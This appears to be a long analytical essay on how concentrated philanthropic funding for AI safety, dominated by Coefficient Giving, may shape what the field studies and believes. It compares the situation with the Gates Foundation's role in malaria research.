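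The 2026 result is much less certain. If the OpenAI Foundation's money doesn't arrive this year, Coefficient's share is 62% and the effective number is 2.4. Coefficient's share could just as easily be lower, because its billion consists of commitments, some for work in later years. If only half of it reached grantees in 2026 and everyone else paid in full, Coefficient would supply 37% of the year's money and the effective number would be 4.8.

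### Money that appears twice

The index treats every funder in the table as a separate source, but some of them share a donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the best-known alternative to Coefficient, recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025, when it evaluated grants for Jaan Tallinn alone. Its main round in 2026 recommended $63.13 million, of which Tallinn supplied $34.10 million and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main funder, supplied $29.03 million. Moskovitz's money accounts for almost all of the increase.

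Moskovitz also offered about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new grant process to which Tallinn offered $10 million. BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers and makes small grants, received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025, out of the $71 million it has raised. Coefficient has since handed its career grants programme to BlueDot, with money to run it. If we remove BlueDot, add Moskovitz's money in both rounds to Coefficient's and count Tallinn's money as one source, the effective number falls from 3.0 to 2.8, and Coefficient and Moskovitz together supply 56% of the 2026 total.

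That correction groups funders by whose money they spend. The result is different if they are grouped by who chooses the grants. Moskovitz's $29 million went through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators, not Coefficient's staff, so those grants did involve some independent judgement. But the smaller funders share evaluators. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz as evaluators, and both are also evaluating applications for Lightcone Commons, alongside Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander.

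Coefficient also advises other donors, so its influence can exceed its main funder's share of the money. More than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion it directed in 2025, across all causes, came from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. If other donors also supplied a fifth of the AI money it directed, Good Ventures would have provided about 58% of the field's philanthropy that year, while Coefficient's staff chose or recommended 72% of it.

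Grantees can look more diversified than they are for the same reasons. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the research nonprofit thanks "a diverse group" and names five principal supporters. Longterm Wiki (2026) reproduces a record of a September 2025 grant from Open Philanthropy to FAR.AI, for $28.7 million over three years. If the announcement counts the full grant, the other four supporters supplied very little of the total. One of those four, CSET, is itself a Coefficient grantee.

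### Coefficient's case for more funders

Coefficient Giving agrees that the funding is too concentrated. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published a month before it changed its name from Open Philanthropy, says that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures account for a large share of AI safety philanthropy, and that other funders can "correct our blind spots and make new bets". It says, for example, that Open Philanthropy was slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more worthwhile, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a small multi-donor fund, had been paying for some of that work in the meantime.

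It also gives practical reasons for wanting other donors. Good Ventures declines some grants that Coefficient's staff think are outstanding, and some conservative policy groups may not be a good fit for it. A group working on European policy benefits from having visibly European donors. Many grantees don't want any single source to supply more than a minority of their budget, so a dollar from someone else can let them accept one more from Good Ventures. For these reasons, Coefficient estimates that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety.

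Nobody outside Coefficient can check that estimate, and Coefficient published it while recruiting donors. The admission about blind spots is more credible, since a funder gains little by inventing its own mistakes. But Coefficient's proposed remedy only partly addresses the problem. A donor who gives $250,000 a year through a portfolio that Coefficient has put together diversifies a grantee's funding but doesn't correct any blind spots in the portfolio. Coefficient seems to recognise this, because it also refers donors to Longview and to the Tactical Opportunities Fund, which choose grants independently of it.

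### Fortunes made in AI

The largest new sources are the AI companies' own shareholders. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience". That programme covers biological and cyber defences and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. By November the foundation had published no list of recipients, and it offers no way to apply for AI safety money. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for the year could easily be wrong by half.

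Longview advises wealthy donors and says it directed more than $60 million to AI in 2025, over twice as much as the year before. Astralis has the strongest claim to be a separate source of funding. It pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. By August 2026 it had raised more than $60 million that year, towards a target of about $100 million.

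These sums are all small compared with what Anthropic's founders and staff may give. The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and other employees have pledged shares too. According to Smith, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI together would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets if both list their shares as planned. Giving away a tenth of that each year would provide $37 billion for all causes, and a twentieth of the $37 billion would equal the 2026 total in Manifund's table. But pledges can fall through. Manifund thinks the $20 million a year that Jed McCaleb's Navigation Fund once announced for AI safety never materialised, and the money promised by FTX disappeared in 2022.

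A crash in AI valuations would hit these donors along with the existing ones. As TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out, the budget for auditing AI would shrink just as the case for auditing it grew stronger. Donors from one laboratory have also worked with the same colleagues, and most of them presumably think that building advanced AI carefully is better than not building it. While they hold shares, they would also lose money if a grantee persuaded a government to restrict their company. On this argument, the field would go from depending on one Facebook fortune to depending on one AI company.

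In October 2026, Coefficient said that it and Good Ventures would by default donate all their shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that no financial interest could influence their funding of AI policy. Donors from Anthropic could remove the same conflict by selling their shares, though they would keep the views they formed at the company.

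The reply is that thousands of employees should not be counted as one donor, because they can disagree with each other and with their employer. Other money is also arriving. The German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years through the GTR fund, NVIDIA has promised British researchers computing worth $250 million over five years, and governments have begun to fund research too. So far the new money reduces the concentration only slightly. Astralis and GTR together make up about 6% of Manifund's 2026 total, and adding NVIDIA's $50 million a year would raise the effective number from 3.0 to 3.2.

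Suppose Anthropic's founders and staff gave $1.85 billion a year to AI safety, doubling the 2026 total. If they gave it in thousands of small, unrelated decisions, the effective number of funders would rise from 3 to about 12. If they all favoured the same grantees, as a single foundation would, the number would stay at 3. If they gave all the money through Coefficient, the number would fall to about 1.7, and Coefficient would direct 77% of total funding.

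Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that nobody knew where so many individuals would give. But Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives, and *We’re building grantmaking.ai*, which announces a public database for smaller projects, predicts that established funders will absorb much of the new money. Newly rich people with full-time jobs need someone to find and check grants for them. Manifund counts 43 grantmaking staff on Coefficient's AI teams, ten people in Longview's AI programme and three publicly named staff working on AI resilience at the OpenAI Foundation. Unless other advisers can hire quickly, the result is likely to be much closer to 3 than to 12, and could be below 3.

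## How a dominant funder can shape what a field believes

In 2025 Coefficient Giving decided or recommended where about 72% of the philanthropic money for AI safety went, and many of its grantees share its view of the danger. The two broad explanations for this agreement are *selection*, where a funder picks people who already agree with it, and *influence*, where its money or standing changes what people say and study. Influence can work in at least three ways, and each should leave different evidence.

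| Mechanism | How it works | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The funder prefers applicants who share its views | Funded and rejected applicants held different views before the decision |
| Agenda-setting | The funder announces what it wants, and people propose that | Work on a topic jumps after a call for proposals and drops when the call closes |
| Self-censorship | People who hope for a grant keep quiet about their objections | They say something different in anonymous surveys, or once they no longer need the money |
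| Deference | People treat the funder's decisions as expert judgement | They change their minds on hearing a decision, without learning the reasons for it |

The mechanisms also occur together. One forum user observed that staff of effective altruist charities come to believe what suits their funding, that the charities choose leaders who fit that funding, and that people with other goals get frustrated and leave.

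### Why agreement cannot separate selection from influence

Suppose a hundred researchers apply for fifty grants. Half think the best way to make AI safer is to test models for dangerous abilities, and the funder agrees. The other half would rather study how models work internally. If the funder picks 45 researchers who agree with it and 5 who don't, 90% of its grantees share its view, though nobody has changed their mind. If it ignores their opinions, it will pick about 25 from each side. If 20 of the 25 who disagree then adopt its view, 90% of its grantees will again agree with it.

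Telling selection from influence would require asking all hundred applicants for their views before the funding decision and again a few years later. Under selection, 90% of the funded group and 10% of the rejected group agree with the funder from the start. Under influence, both groups start at 50% and only the funded group shifts toward the funder's view.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the later opinions of AI safety applicants who narrowly won or missed a grant, but some funders could make one from their own records. At the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder of work on catastrophic risks, managers score applications from −5 to +5 and approve those whose average passes a threshold, which at one point was 2.9. Applicants who scored 2.8 and 3.0 are probably much alike, so if their opinions differed years later, the grant would be a likely cause.

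Although every grantee in the first case reached an opinion unaided, selection can produce 90% agreement whether the funder's view is right or wrong, as long as at least 45 applicants share it. The civil servant who counts grantees therefore learns nothing from the 90%. She would learn more from the original split among the applicants, which was even.

A funder and its grantees can also agree because they saw the same new evidence, or because the funder learned from the grantees. For example, Cotra came to defer on timelines to engineers at Redwood Research, an Open Philanthropy grantee.

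### What grantmakers ask for

In October 2024 Thomas Barnes added up Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants for the year so far and found $28 million, of which 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. That left about $9 million for all other technical safety research. Coefficient later put its technical safety grants for all of 2024 at $46 million. If the two totals cover the same kinds of work, evaluations and benchmarks received at least 41% of the year's money, even if they got none of the remaining $18 million.

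Open Philanthropy had asked for much of this work. In November 2023 it invited proposals for benchmarks that test AI agents on realistic tasks, so Barnes's 68% partly reflects what the funder requested. The figure is a poor guide to what researchers would have chosen if someone had offered them money for safety work without specifying a topic.

Researchers were interested in evaluations before the call. The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit, tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before OpenAI released it in March 2023, eight months ahead of the call. Open Philanthropy's public grants to the centre in 2021 and 2022 totalled only $265,000. The larger sums that came later drew many more people into the work.

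Barnes's percentages are now out of date. Coefficient's technical safety grants more than tripled in 2025, and its 2026 grant to the alignment organisation Resolution is larger than all of those 2025 grants combined. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, a research group that raised $599,700 in 2023, according to *when you donate can matter more than where* (2026). Nobody seems to have repeated Barnes's breakdown for the 226 AI safety grants that Manifund counts for Coefficient in 2025.

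One dominant funder's mistake can leave a gap in the whole field. Coefficient, for example, has admitted that it was slow to recognise the rising value of technical safety research. If there had been ten funders of similar size, some of the others would probably have noticed sooner. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund did notice, but in 2025 Coefficient gave 27 times as much money as that fund did. Researchers who could not find a grant may have taken other jobs, and a later survey of the field's opinions would miss them.

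The clearest case in governance is policy on computing power. Tim Hwang published a paper in March 2018 on how computing hardware could help people govern AI. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million to set up CSET, whose analysts later studied the chip supply chain and export controls in detail. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. The idea predates the grant, and people had security reasons for chip controls that were unrelated to Open Philanthropy. But the grant paid for years of detailed work, which made this proposal easier for officials to adopt than rival proposals that nobody had paid to develop. If chip policy has many more experts than some other policy, that is partly because it received more funding.

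Calls for proposals at least leave a public record. Coefficient Giving paused its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance soon after the deadline of 25 January 2026, partly to give staff more time to seek out projects themselves. Its chief executive's annual letter also promised "more proactive and ambitious grantmaking" in 2026. A former member of its governance team says this can mean writing the plan for a new organisation and then looking for someone to found it. Jake Mendel, of the technical safety team, says he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals, for instance by pitching research agendas to promising researchers and steering applicants towards more ambitious plans.

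This may well produce better projects, but it makes the funder's influence harder to trace, because outsiders can't compare a private conversation with the work that followed, as they can with a public call.

The former grantmaker also gives an innocent explanation for some of the gaps. Only about 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants full time. While at Coefficient, he regularly saw proposals get rejected or delayed too long, even though they were probably good enough, because nobody had time to assess them properly. A rejected applicant can't tell whether an expert found a flaw or nobody looked closely.

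### Treating a grant decision as expert advice

Abraham Rowe, who has worked for charities inside and outside effective altruism, thinks that effective altruists give funders' opinions far too much weight. In a draft he published in March 2025, he recalls that staff at charities outside effective altruism saw funders as useful outsiders who often had bad ideas about the work. Within it, he saw an organisation make a major change of strategy after a funder sent about three sentences of feedback. Two leaders separately told him that they didn't fully understand an argument but had moved heavily towards it because a funder believed it.

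Rowe accepts that funders can compare many projects and have no personal stake in believing that any one of them will succeed. But he argues that they hear too little bad news. Grantees have reason to hide their failures, and few will criticise a rival when talking to a funder, for fear of looking uncooperative. Some grantmakers have also never done the work they are judging. According to Rowe, one funder based its evaluations mainly on another's opinions, and the projects it supported achieved nothing, for reasons that insiders had foreseen.

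He withheld the names, so nobody can check these stories, and he described the draft as "extremely low-confidence". Much of his evidence comes from animal welfare. He guessed that groups working on catastrophic risks were more willing to give funders bad news, so his argument is weaker for AI strategy.

Some readers thought funders' power explained more of the agreement than respect for their judgement did. A charity that depends on one funder may follow its priorities to survive, while its staff privately disagree. But another commenter pointed out that people who spend years on a project for the money tend to persuade themselves that it matters. If they also defer to the funder's judgement, they count its opinion twice. He suggested that people give a funder's opinions almost no weight in forming their beliefs, even if they have to let those opinions affect what they do. That goes too far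 when a funder explains its reasons or has relevant experience, but it is sensible for an unexplained refusal.

The head of a charity that gets most of its money elsewhere found Rowe's stories bizarre and could hardly imagine deferring to a funder. He also said that large international charities change direction to win new grants, so this behavior is not unique to effective altruism. Adopting the funder's reasons as one's own may be more unusual.

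People can also defer to opinions that a funder doesn't hold. A critic who knows people at Open Philanthropy and among its grantees thought both groups were playing down how much they worried about extinction, because each believed that speaking plainly would look embarrassing or do harm. If he is right, the funder could change what people say without asking them to.

Self-censorship is the hardest of the four mechanisms to document, because people who keep quiet leave no record. Another critic reported hearing that Open Philanthropy had made some people reluctant to advocate AI safety policies in public, for fear of harming Anthropic, but gave no specific case. People do have an incentive to keep quiet. Rowe notes that everyone at an organisation could lose their jobs over one bad conversation with a dominant funder. The former Coefficient grantmaker says that a badly worded email can have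 more influence than its author intended.

### Advocacy that did not get funded

Critics also complain that the main funders neglected campaigns to slow or restrict AI. One noted that Jaan Tallinn's money had begun going to such groups, while people around Open Philanthropy still preferred to work with AI companies and national security officials. The two funders were choosing from much the same field at the same time, so their different choices are some evidence that funders' own views affect which strategies get developed.

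Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, has made the most detailed complaint. He counted three researchers for every advocate working on AI governance in the United States. On the funders' own teams, he counted four people with an academic style of work for every political advocate, and he suspected that these teams favoured work like their own. He also published the refusals his group had received. In its letter, Open Philanthropy praised the group's policy thinking but doubted its political skill, and said the group did not clear the funder's "especially high bar" for lobbying organisations. It gave no scores or benchmarks.

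Green-Lowe is a disappointed applicant, and other funders gave him different reasons for rejecting him. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund feared that his group would blur its message about extinction to gain influence. Longview said only that it had found more promising opportunities. One of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". The different reasons suggest that these funders were not all copying Open Philanthropy, though at least one evaluator relied mainly on other people's judgment.

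Green-Lowe wants funders to score applications against written criteria, as many conventional foundations do. Open Philanthropy did publish criteria, including an applicant's track record and "strategic judgment", but said it weighed them as a whole. Assessing strategic judgment could lead a funder to favor applicants who agree with it, even unintentionally, because a grantmaker who thinks lobbying is premature will probably see poor judgment in someone who wants to lobby now. Publishing a separate score for each criterion would at least show whether an application failed because the group lobbied badly or because the funder disagreed with its strategy.

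In late 2024 Luke Muehlhauser replied to criticisms of his governance team at Open Philanthropy. He denied that the team had one view, and said that staff often disagreed about which grants were good enough and had never settled the matter by majority vote. Critics had said that Good Ventures would not fund groups on the political right. He acknowledged that it had declined to fund some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, but said his team recommended such groups to other donors and that good opportunities were scarcer than money. One critic doubted this, arguing that the funders' earlier choices had kept Muehlhauser from meeting many of the people who could do such work.

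To show that Open Philanthropy tolerated dissent, Muehlhauser posted examples of its staff and grantees criticising leading AI companies. A reader questioned some of the names, and Muehlhauser conceded that two worked for a publication that Open Philanthropy had never funded. The remaining examples support his point about criticism of AI companies, but criticising one's own funder is riskier. The reader agreed that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with people who criticised it, but guessed that criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz could cost someone a grant.

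Muehlhauser took the danger seriously when he made these decisions. He says that his independent impression since 2010 has been that superintelligence, if anyone builds it under anything close to current conditions, will probably kill or disempower everyone, though his all-things-considered view is more agnostic. He also thinks that people who are sure of disaster should say so loudly, because lack of political will is the greatest obstacle, but that public argument is only a small part of the work. He and Green-Lowe seem to disagree mainly about how to get governments to act.

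Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute. Critics feared that the fellows would direct attention to speculative catastrophes and away from present harms. Such a programme could spread a funder's priorities through its choice of whom to train and place, even if no one told the fellows what to think.

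### Shares and conflicts of interest

Some critics suspect a financial motive. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged that Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic ultimately help pay for METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the allegation without verifying it. Moskovitz replied that the shares belonged entirely to his foundation and did not benefit him. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models for testing.

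Tuna told Forbes India that the couple had moved the shares into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, partly to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. In November 2025 the shares were worth an estimated $500 million. Protos calculated that they could since have grown to more than $7 billion if the couple owned as much as 0.8% of Anthropic. Even if the couple gained nothing personally, a foundation with such a holding would have more to give away if the company did well. Coefficient's October 2026 policy of donating such shares to a malaria charity by default should remove that incentive, if Coefficient and Good Ventures follow it.

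Selling or donating shares would not stop any of the four mechanisms, since a funder with no financial interest can still prefer people who agree with it. Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules do not address that preference either. Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, grantmakers must disclose when family, partners, close friends, past employers or mentors might benefit from a grant. The organisation may then bring in an independent reviewer or remove the grantmaker from the decision. These rules are sensible protections against favouritism, but they do not require a grantmaker to disclose that an applicant shares her opinions about AI. It is hard to see how a rule requiring this could work when a funder wants its staff to have opinions.

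### Paying people to disagree

Two funders tried to counter these pressures by offering prizes for arguments that might change their minds. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund published its forecasts, which put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100. The fund estimated a 15% chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, people would lose control of it and suffer an existential catastrophe. It offered $500,000 to anyone who moved that last estimate below 7% or above 35%, and $1.5 million for moving it below 3% or above 75%. It also planned smaller prizes for work that a panel of superforecasters found informative. The fund collapsed in November, before choosing any winners.

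Open Philanthropy ran its own contest in 2023, offering a total of $225,000 for essays on whether AGI would arrive by 2043 and on the danger of losing control of it. A panel of its staff judged the essays by how much they informed the judges' thinking, whether by changing a judge's central estimate or degree of uncertainty, or by clarifying a concept or a point of disagreement. The prizes did not depend on changing any published estimate.

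The two first prizes, of $50,000 each, went to essays that challenged common views in the field. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that interest rates would be much higher if financial markets expected transformative AI in the next few decades. Quintin Pope argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI capabilities to leap suddenly beyond our ability to align them. One of the four other winning essays estimated a less than 1% chance that AI systems would learn by default to feign good behaviour.

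Jason Schukraft, who helped run the contest, told readers not to interpret the winning entries as "collectively moving our views a ton". He explained that the judges had looked for the best challenges to their worldview, so they were not surprised that the winners were more sceptical about the risk than the judges were. Some readers had worried that Open Philanthropy was becoming less concerned just as the problem became urgent. Others asked which arguments had changed a judge's mind, and by how much. One predicted that most of the effort would be wasted, because nobody outside the panel knew which points the judges had accepted or rejected.

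The contest is good evidence that Open Philanthropy would pay for sceptical arguments and publicise them, but weak evidence that such arguments could change its grants. Under the Future Fund's rules, outsiders could have compared the fund's probabilities before and after, although the fund would still have decided for itself whether it had been persuaded. Both contests were also about the probability of AGI and of disaster, so nobody could compete by arguing, as Green-Lowe did, that the money was going to the wrong kind of work.

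In its later statements, Open Philanthropy moved away from the winners' conclusions. By 2025 Berger and Oehlsen regarded even its 2016 forecast of transformative AI as possibly too cautious. Two years of rapid progress in AI are enough to explain this shift, and a sceptical essay from early 2023 could have been well argued and still be less convincing by 2025.

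## The Gates Foundation and malaria research as a precedent

Malaria researchers argued over a dominant funder in 2008, and clinical trials have since settled part of that argument. That February, the press reported a memorandum by Arata Kochi, head of the World Health Organization (WHO) malaria programme. Kochi wrote that many of the world's leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'" in which each scientist's Gates Foundation funding was linked to that of the others. As a result, he wrote, "each has a vested interest to safeguard the work of the others". *Lessons Learned From Successful Papanicolaou Cytology Cervical Cancer Prevention* quotes these passages and applies the same warning to cervical cancer research.

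Kochi feared that the foundation would lower the quality of peer review and could end the WHO's policymaking role, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation* (2008). The WHO called the memorandum the view of one department. The foundation rejected the charge and denied holding researchers captive, as Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?* reports.

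*Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*, by researchers associated with six malaria programmes the foundation funded, later disputed a similar accusation, that it awarded grants through personal networks without independent review. These researchers knew how the foundation had treated their own applications, but Kochi doubted the independence of people in their position. He had an interest too, since his programme stood to lose influence. The Center for Global Development's *Arata Kochi* (2006) had praised him for seeing that malaria, a "currently divisive field", needed more consensus. A field that divided in 2006 is unlikely to have become a cartel within two years, though its members could still have been reluctant to criticise one another's grants.

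### The foundation's share of the money

The best figures on malaria research funding come from G-FINDER, a yearly survey of spending on new drugs, vaccines and other products for neglected diseases. It leaves out the cost of delivering nets and treatment. Moran, Guzman and colleagues (2009) reported the first survey's results in *Neglected Disease Research and Development*, counting $468.5 million for malaria in 2007. They checked the larger grants that funders reported against what recipients said they had received.

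| Year | Malaria research funding | Gates Foundation | US National Institutes of Health (NIH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $612m | 30% | 19% |
| 2023 | $690m | 26% | 29% |
| 2024 | about $730m | 24% | 27% |

The 2009 figures come from *Control of malaria and other vector-borne protozoan diseases in the tropics*, which also attributes 85% of the growth in malaria research funding to the two funders. The 2023 figures come from Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025), and the 2024 figures from Wanyoike's *Top funders for malaria-related research and development globally* (2025). The 2024 total is calculated from the shares it reports.

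The foundation's share has fallen, but so has the number of large funders. Impact Global Health counted 10 that gave at least $10 million in 2023, down from 15 in 2018.

The Gates Foundation's quarter of malaria research money is a share of funding from all sources, so it isn't directly comparable to the 72% of AI safety philanthropy that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. The foundation supplied 83% of philanthropic funding for research on all neglected diseases in 2023, according to Impact Global Health. Malaria research is less concentrated because governments and drug companies pay for so much of it. On the 2024 shares, its effective number of funders is between 4 and 8, depending on how the half that came from neither the NIH nor the foundation was divided. The effective number of philanthropic funders of AI safety was about 1.9 in 2025.

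The best evidence of the Gates Foundation's dominance comes from G-FINDER, a survey that the foundation commissioned and still pays for. Open Philanthropy has given core funding to the organisation that now publishes it. Despite this funding, Moran and colleagues wrote that research on neglected diseases was "heavily reliant on a mere handful of donors".

### Preventive treatment for infants

The scientific dispute behind the memorandum was about a proposal to give every infant a full dose of an antimalarial drug at routine vaccinations, whether or not the child was infected. In 2001 a Tanzanian trial of one such drug, sulphadoxine-pyrimethamine, found a *protective efficacy* of 59% against clinical malaria, meaning that treated infants had 41 episodes for every 100 in the comparison group.

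In *When “Good Evidence” Is Not Enough*, D'Souza and Parkhurst (2018) use documents and 29 interviews to reconstruct what followed. In 2003 the trial's researchers formed a consortium, funded by the Gates Foundation, with other scientists and with staff of the WHO and UNICEF. The consortium's members expected to have enough evidence for a policy recommendation by the end of 2005. One interviewee recalled a planned date called the "green line", when the evidence would go to the WHO and a recommendation would follow. This person thought the consortium's biggest error was to assume in advance that the data would support a recommendation.

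Later trials found a much smaller benefit. Efficacy was 25% in northern Ghana and about the same in Mozambique, according to *Can changes in malaria transmission intensity explain prolonged protection*. Protection had lasted into the second year of life in Tanzania but did not in Ghana.

The trial in Mozambique used the same protocol as the one in Tanzania. Menendez, Schellenberg and colleagues compared the two and tried to explain why their results differed in *Varying efficacy of intermittent preventive treatment for malaria in infants*, published in September 2007, five months before the memorandum became public. Seven of the eight researchers who reported the original Tanzanian trial signed the comparison. If scientists were protecting one another's results, as Kochi alleged, these seven had the most reason to play down the discrepancy, yet they published a paper about it.

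The WHO's advisers, meanwhile, changed their minds twice:

- *October 2006.* An expert group reviewed 11 studies, three of them unpublished, and advised countries to begin treatment with rigorous monitoring.
- *Early 2007.* New trial results reported severe adverse reactions that earlier trials had not. The WHO cancelled the last meeting needed to approve the advice.
- *Mid-2007.* The Gates Foundation, trying to speed things up, commissioned a separate review from the US Institute of Medicine.
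- *October 2007.* The WHO's expert group withdrew its advice. It called the treatment promising but wanted to wait for more data.
- *July 2008.* The Institute of Medicine concluded that the treatment was "worthy of further investment".
- *April 2009.* The WHO's expert group endorsed the treatment, and the WHO then recommended it.

By then researchers had pooled six trials of the drug. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Intermittent Preventive Treatment for Malaria in Infants* gives the combined efficacy as 30% against clinical malaria, with a plausible range of 20% to 39%, and 38% against hospital admissions with malaria parasites. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy and Safety*, the WHO recommended the treatment only where malaria is a significant burden among infants and the parasites are still sensitive to the drug. The second condition matters because the standard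 drug did not work at one site in northern Tanzania. Another drug, mefloquine, reduced malaria episodes there by 38%.

The protection was also brief. In Ghana and Gabon, each dose reduced malaria for 30 to 60 days, according to *Therapeutic and prophylactic effect of intermittent preventive anti-malarial treatment in infants*. After the third dose wore off, the treated children had a higher risk than the others, mainly at the Ghanaian site. In a Tanzanian trial, *Duration of Protection Against Clinical Malaria Provided by Three Regimens* found good evidence of protection from the standard drug only in the first month after treatment.

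The treatment does work, but about half as well as the first trial suggested. It would have been a mistake to dismiss it because of who paid for the research, or to believe the 59% figure because so many experts were enthusiastic.

Kochi's complaint about the structure of the field was still fair. The foundation funded both the consortium and the outside review of its work. It was also one of the WHO's largest donors, and it later paid for the reform that gave the WHO a new malaria advisory committee. The consortium included a WHO employee, although the WHO was supposed to judge the consortium's evidence. One interviewee was indignant when the WHO objected to this arrangement, but came to agree with the objection after working at the WHO. Several others found the Institute of Medicine's review irritating or undermining, and interviewees doubted that it affected the WHO's decision.

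The foundation's money alone can't explain why people distrusted the first treatment, because it also paid for many of the studies of a second one that was accepted more smoothly. This was *seasonal malaria chemoprevention*, which gives young children monthly doses during the months when malaria is worst. Its first trial found an efficacy of 86%, and the pooled figure was 75%. The WHO's expert group endorsed it unanimously at a single formal meeting in 2011. D'Souza and Parkhurst attribute the smoother process partly to consistent results, which came from places with similar patterns of malaria, and partly to researchers who did not appear to be lobbying.

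### The call for eradication

In October 2007 Bill and Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria, which means ending it everywhere. (Ending it in one country or region is called *elimination*.) The WHO had attempted eradication from 1955 to 1969. In her foreword to *Staying the Course?* (Moran, Guzman and colleagues, 2011), Awa Marie Coll-Seck, who led the Roll Back Malaria Partnership, recalls that the campaign cleared malaria from Europe, North America and several other regions. Then drugs and insecticides began to fail, and cases and deaths rose dramatically in countries that had come close to elimination, such as Sri Lanka.

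After that experience, people in global health were cautious about naming eradication as the goal. Devex's *Gates Foundation shapes investments to 'accelerate to zero' on malaria* quotes Melinda Gates telling the 2007 meeting that "any goal short of eradicating malaria is accepting malaria", and credits her with helping to start an industry-wide shift. The foundation's standing was only one cause. Coll-Seck says that spectacular declines in malaria in places such as Zanzibar and Eritrea had encouraged world leaders to call for eradication, although the foundation was the main funder of the report for which she wrote the foreword.

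Other bodies moved quickly. Roll Back Malaria, a partnership of governments, research institutions and companies, had a Global Malaria Action Plan by 2008, which Coll-Seck describes as a plan to end the disease, and a Malaria Eradication Research Agenda existed by 2011. The new goal changed what scientists worked on, according to KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation’s Goal To Eradicate Malaria*. The foundation heavily emphasised a vaccine that would stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria from a vaccinated person to anyone else, but would not stop that person from catching it. Such a vaccine makes much more sense for eradicating the disease than for protecting a particular child. Six years after the original call, the foundation was planning to coordinate the whole malaria community's efforts towards eradication, as KFF's *Gates Foundation Recommits To Coordinating Malaria Eradication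 Efforts* reports.

The goal of eradicating malaria spread despite experts' doubts. In March 2008, hardly any experts expected malaria to disappear within the next few decades, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Elimination of Malaria May Not Be Feasible, Experts Warn* (2008). Kochi thought the money would do more good if spent on mosquito nets. The WHO's strategy for 2016 to 2030 uses the phrase "accelerating toward elimination", a more modest goal than eradication.

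There were still 282 million malaria cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, slightly more than the year before, according to UN News (2025). It also reports that 47 countries are now certified free of malaria and that control efforts since 2000 have averted 14 million deaths. Seventeen years is too short to show that such an ambitious goal can't be reached, but the sceptics of 2008 have been right so far. Nobody can observe how many people would have died if the field had kept to controlling the disease, so these figures cannot show whether the call for eradication was a mistake.

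### How far the comparison holds for AI strategy

Kochi's complaint about structure applies at least as strongly to AI strategy. Malaria scientists turned down by the Gates Foundation can apply to the NIH, which now spends slightly more on the disease, but AI strategists turned down by Coefficient Giving have no comparable alternative. Both funders have also paid for reviews of work they had supported. The reviewers Open Philanthropy paid to assess Carlsmith's report disagreed enormously, so paying for a review doesn't necessarily produce agreement.

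Repeated trials are the more reassuring part of the malaria story, but they are harder to apply to AI strategy. The treatment for infants earned its recommendation because trials in several countries could contradict the first one, and some did. No trial can test a forecast that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. Researchers can check some of the forecast's inputs, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, but they have to extrapolate much of the rest from existing AI systems. Malaria researchers got very different results from the same drug and protocol in two African countries, and AI strategists usually extrapolate much further than from one country to another.

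Malaria researchers can also check their views against death counts, although this is not a perfect safeguard. In early February 2008 Kochi told the New York Times that child deaths from malaria had fallen by 50% to 60% in Zambia, Ethiopia and Rwanda. A critic quoted in GiveWell's *Malaria “success story” questioned* (2009) called the report behind these figures dubious and complained that Bill and Melinda Gates were still repeating them after others had discredited them. So Kochi, one of the foundation's best-known critics, had endorsed the same bad figures as its leaders. But other people could check the deaths and object. If AI strategists are wrong about a catastrophe that hasn't happened, there may be nothing comparable to check for many years.

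The WHO could also refuse the foundation, even though it took the foundation's money. Its expert group withdrew its advice in 2007 while the foundation was pressing for a decision. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute might play a similar role in disputes about what existing models can do. In a dispute about the probability of an AI catastrophe, they could point out that the reviewers all depend on one funder, but they would have no pooled trial results to settle the question.

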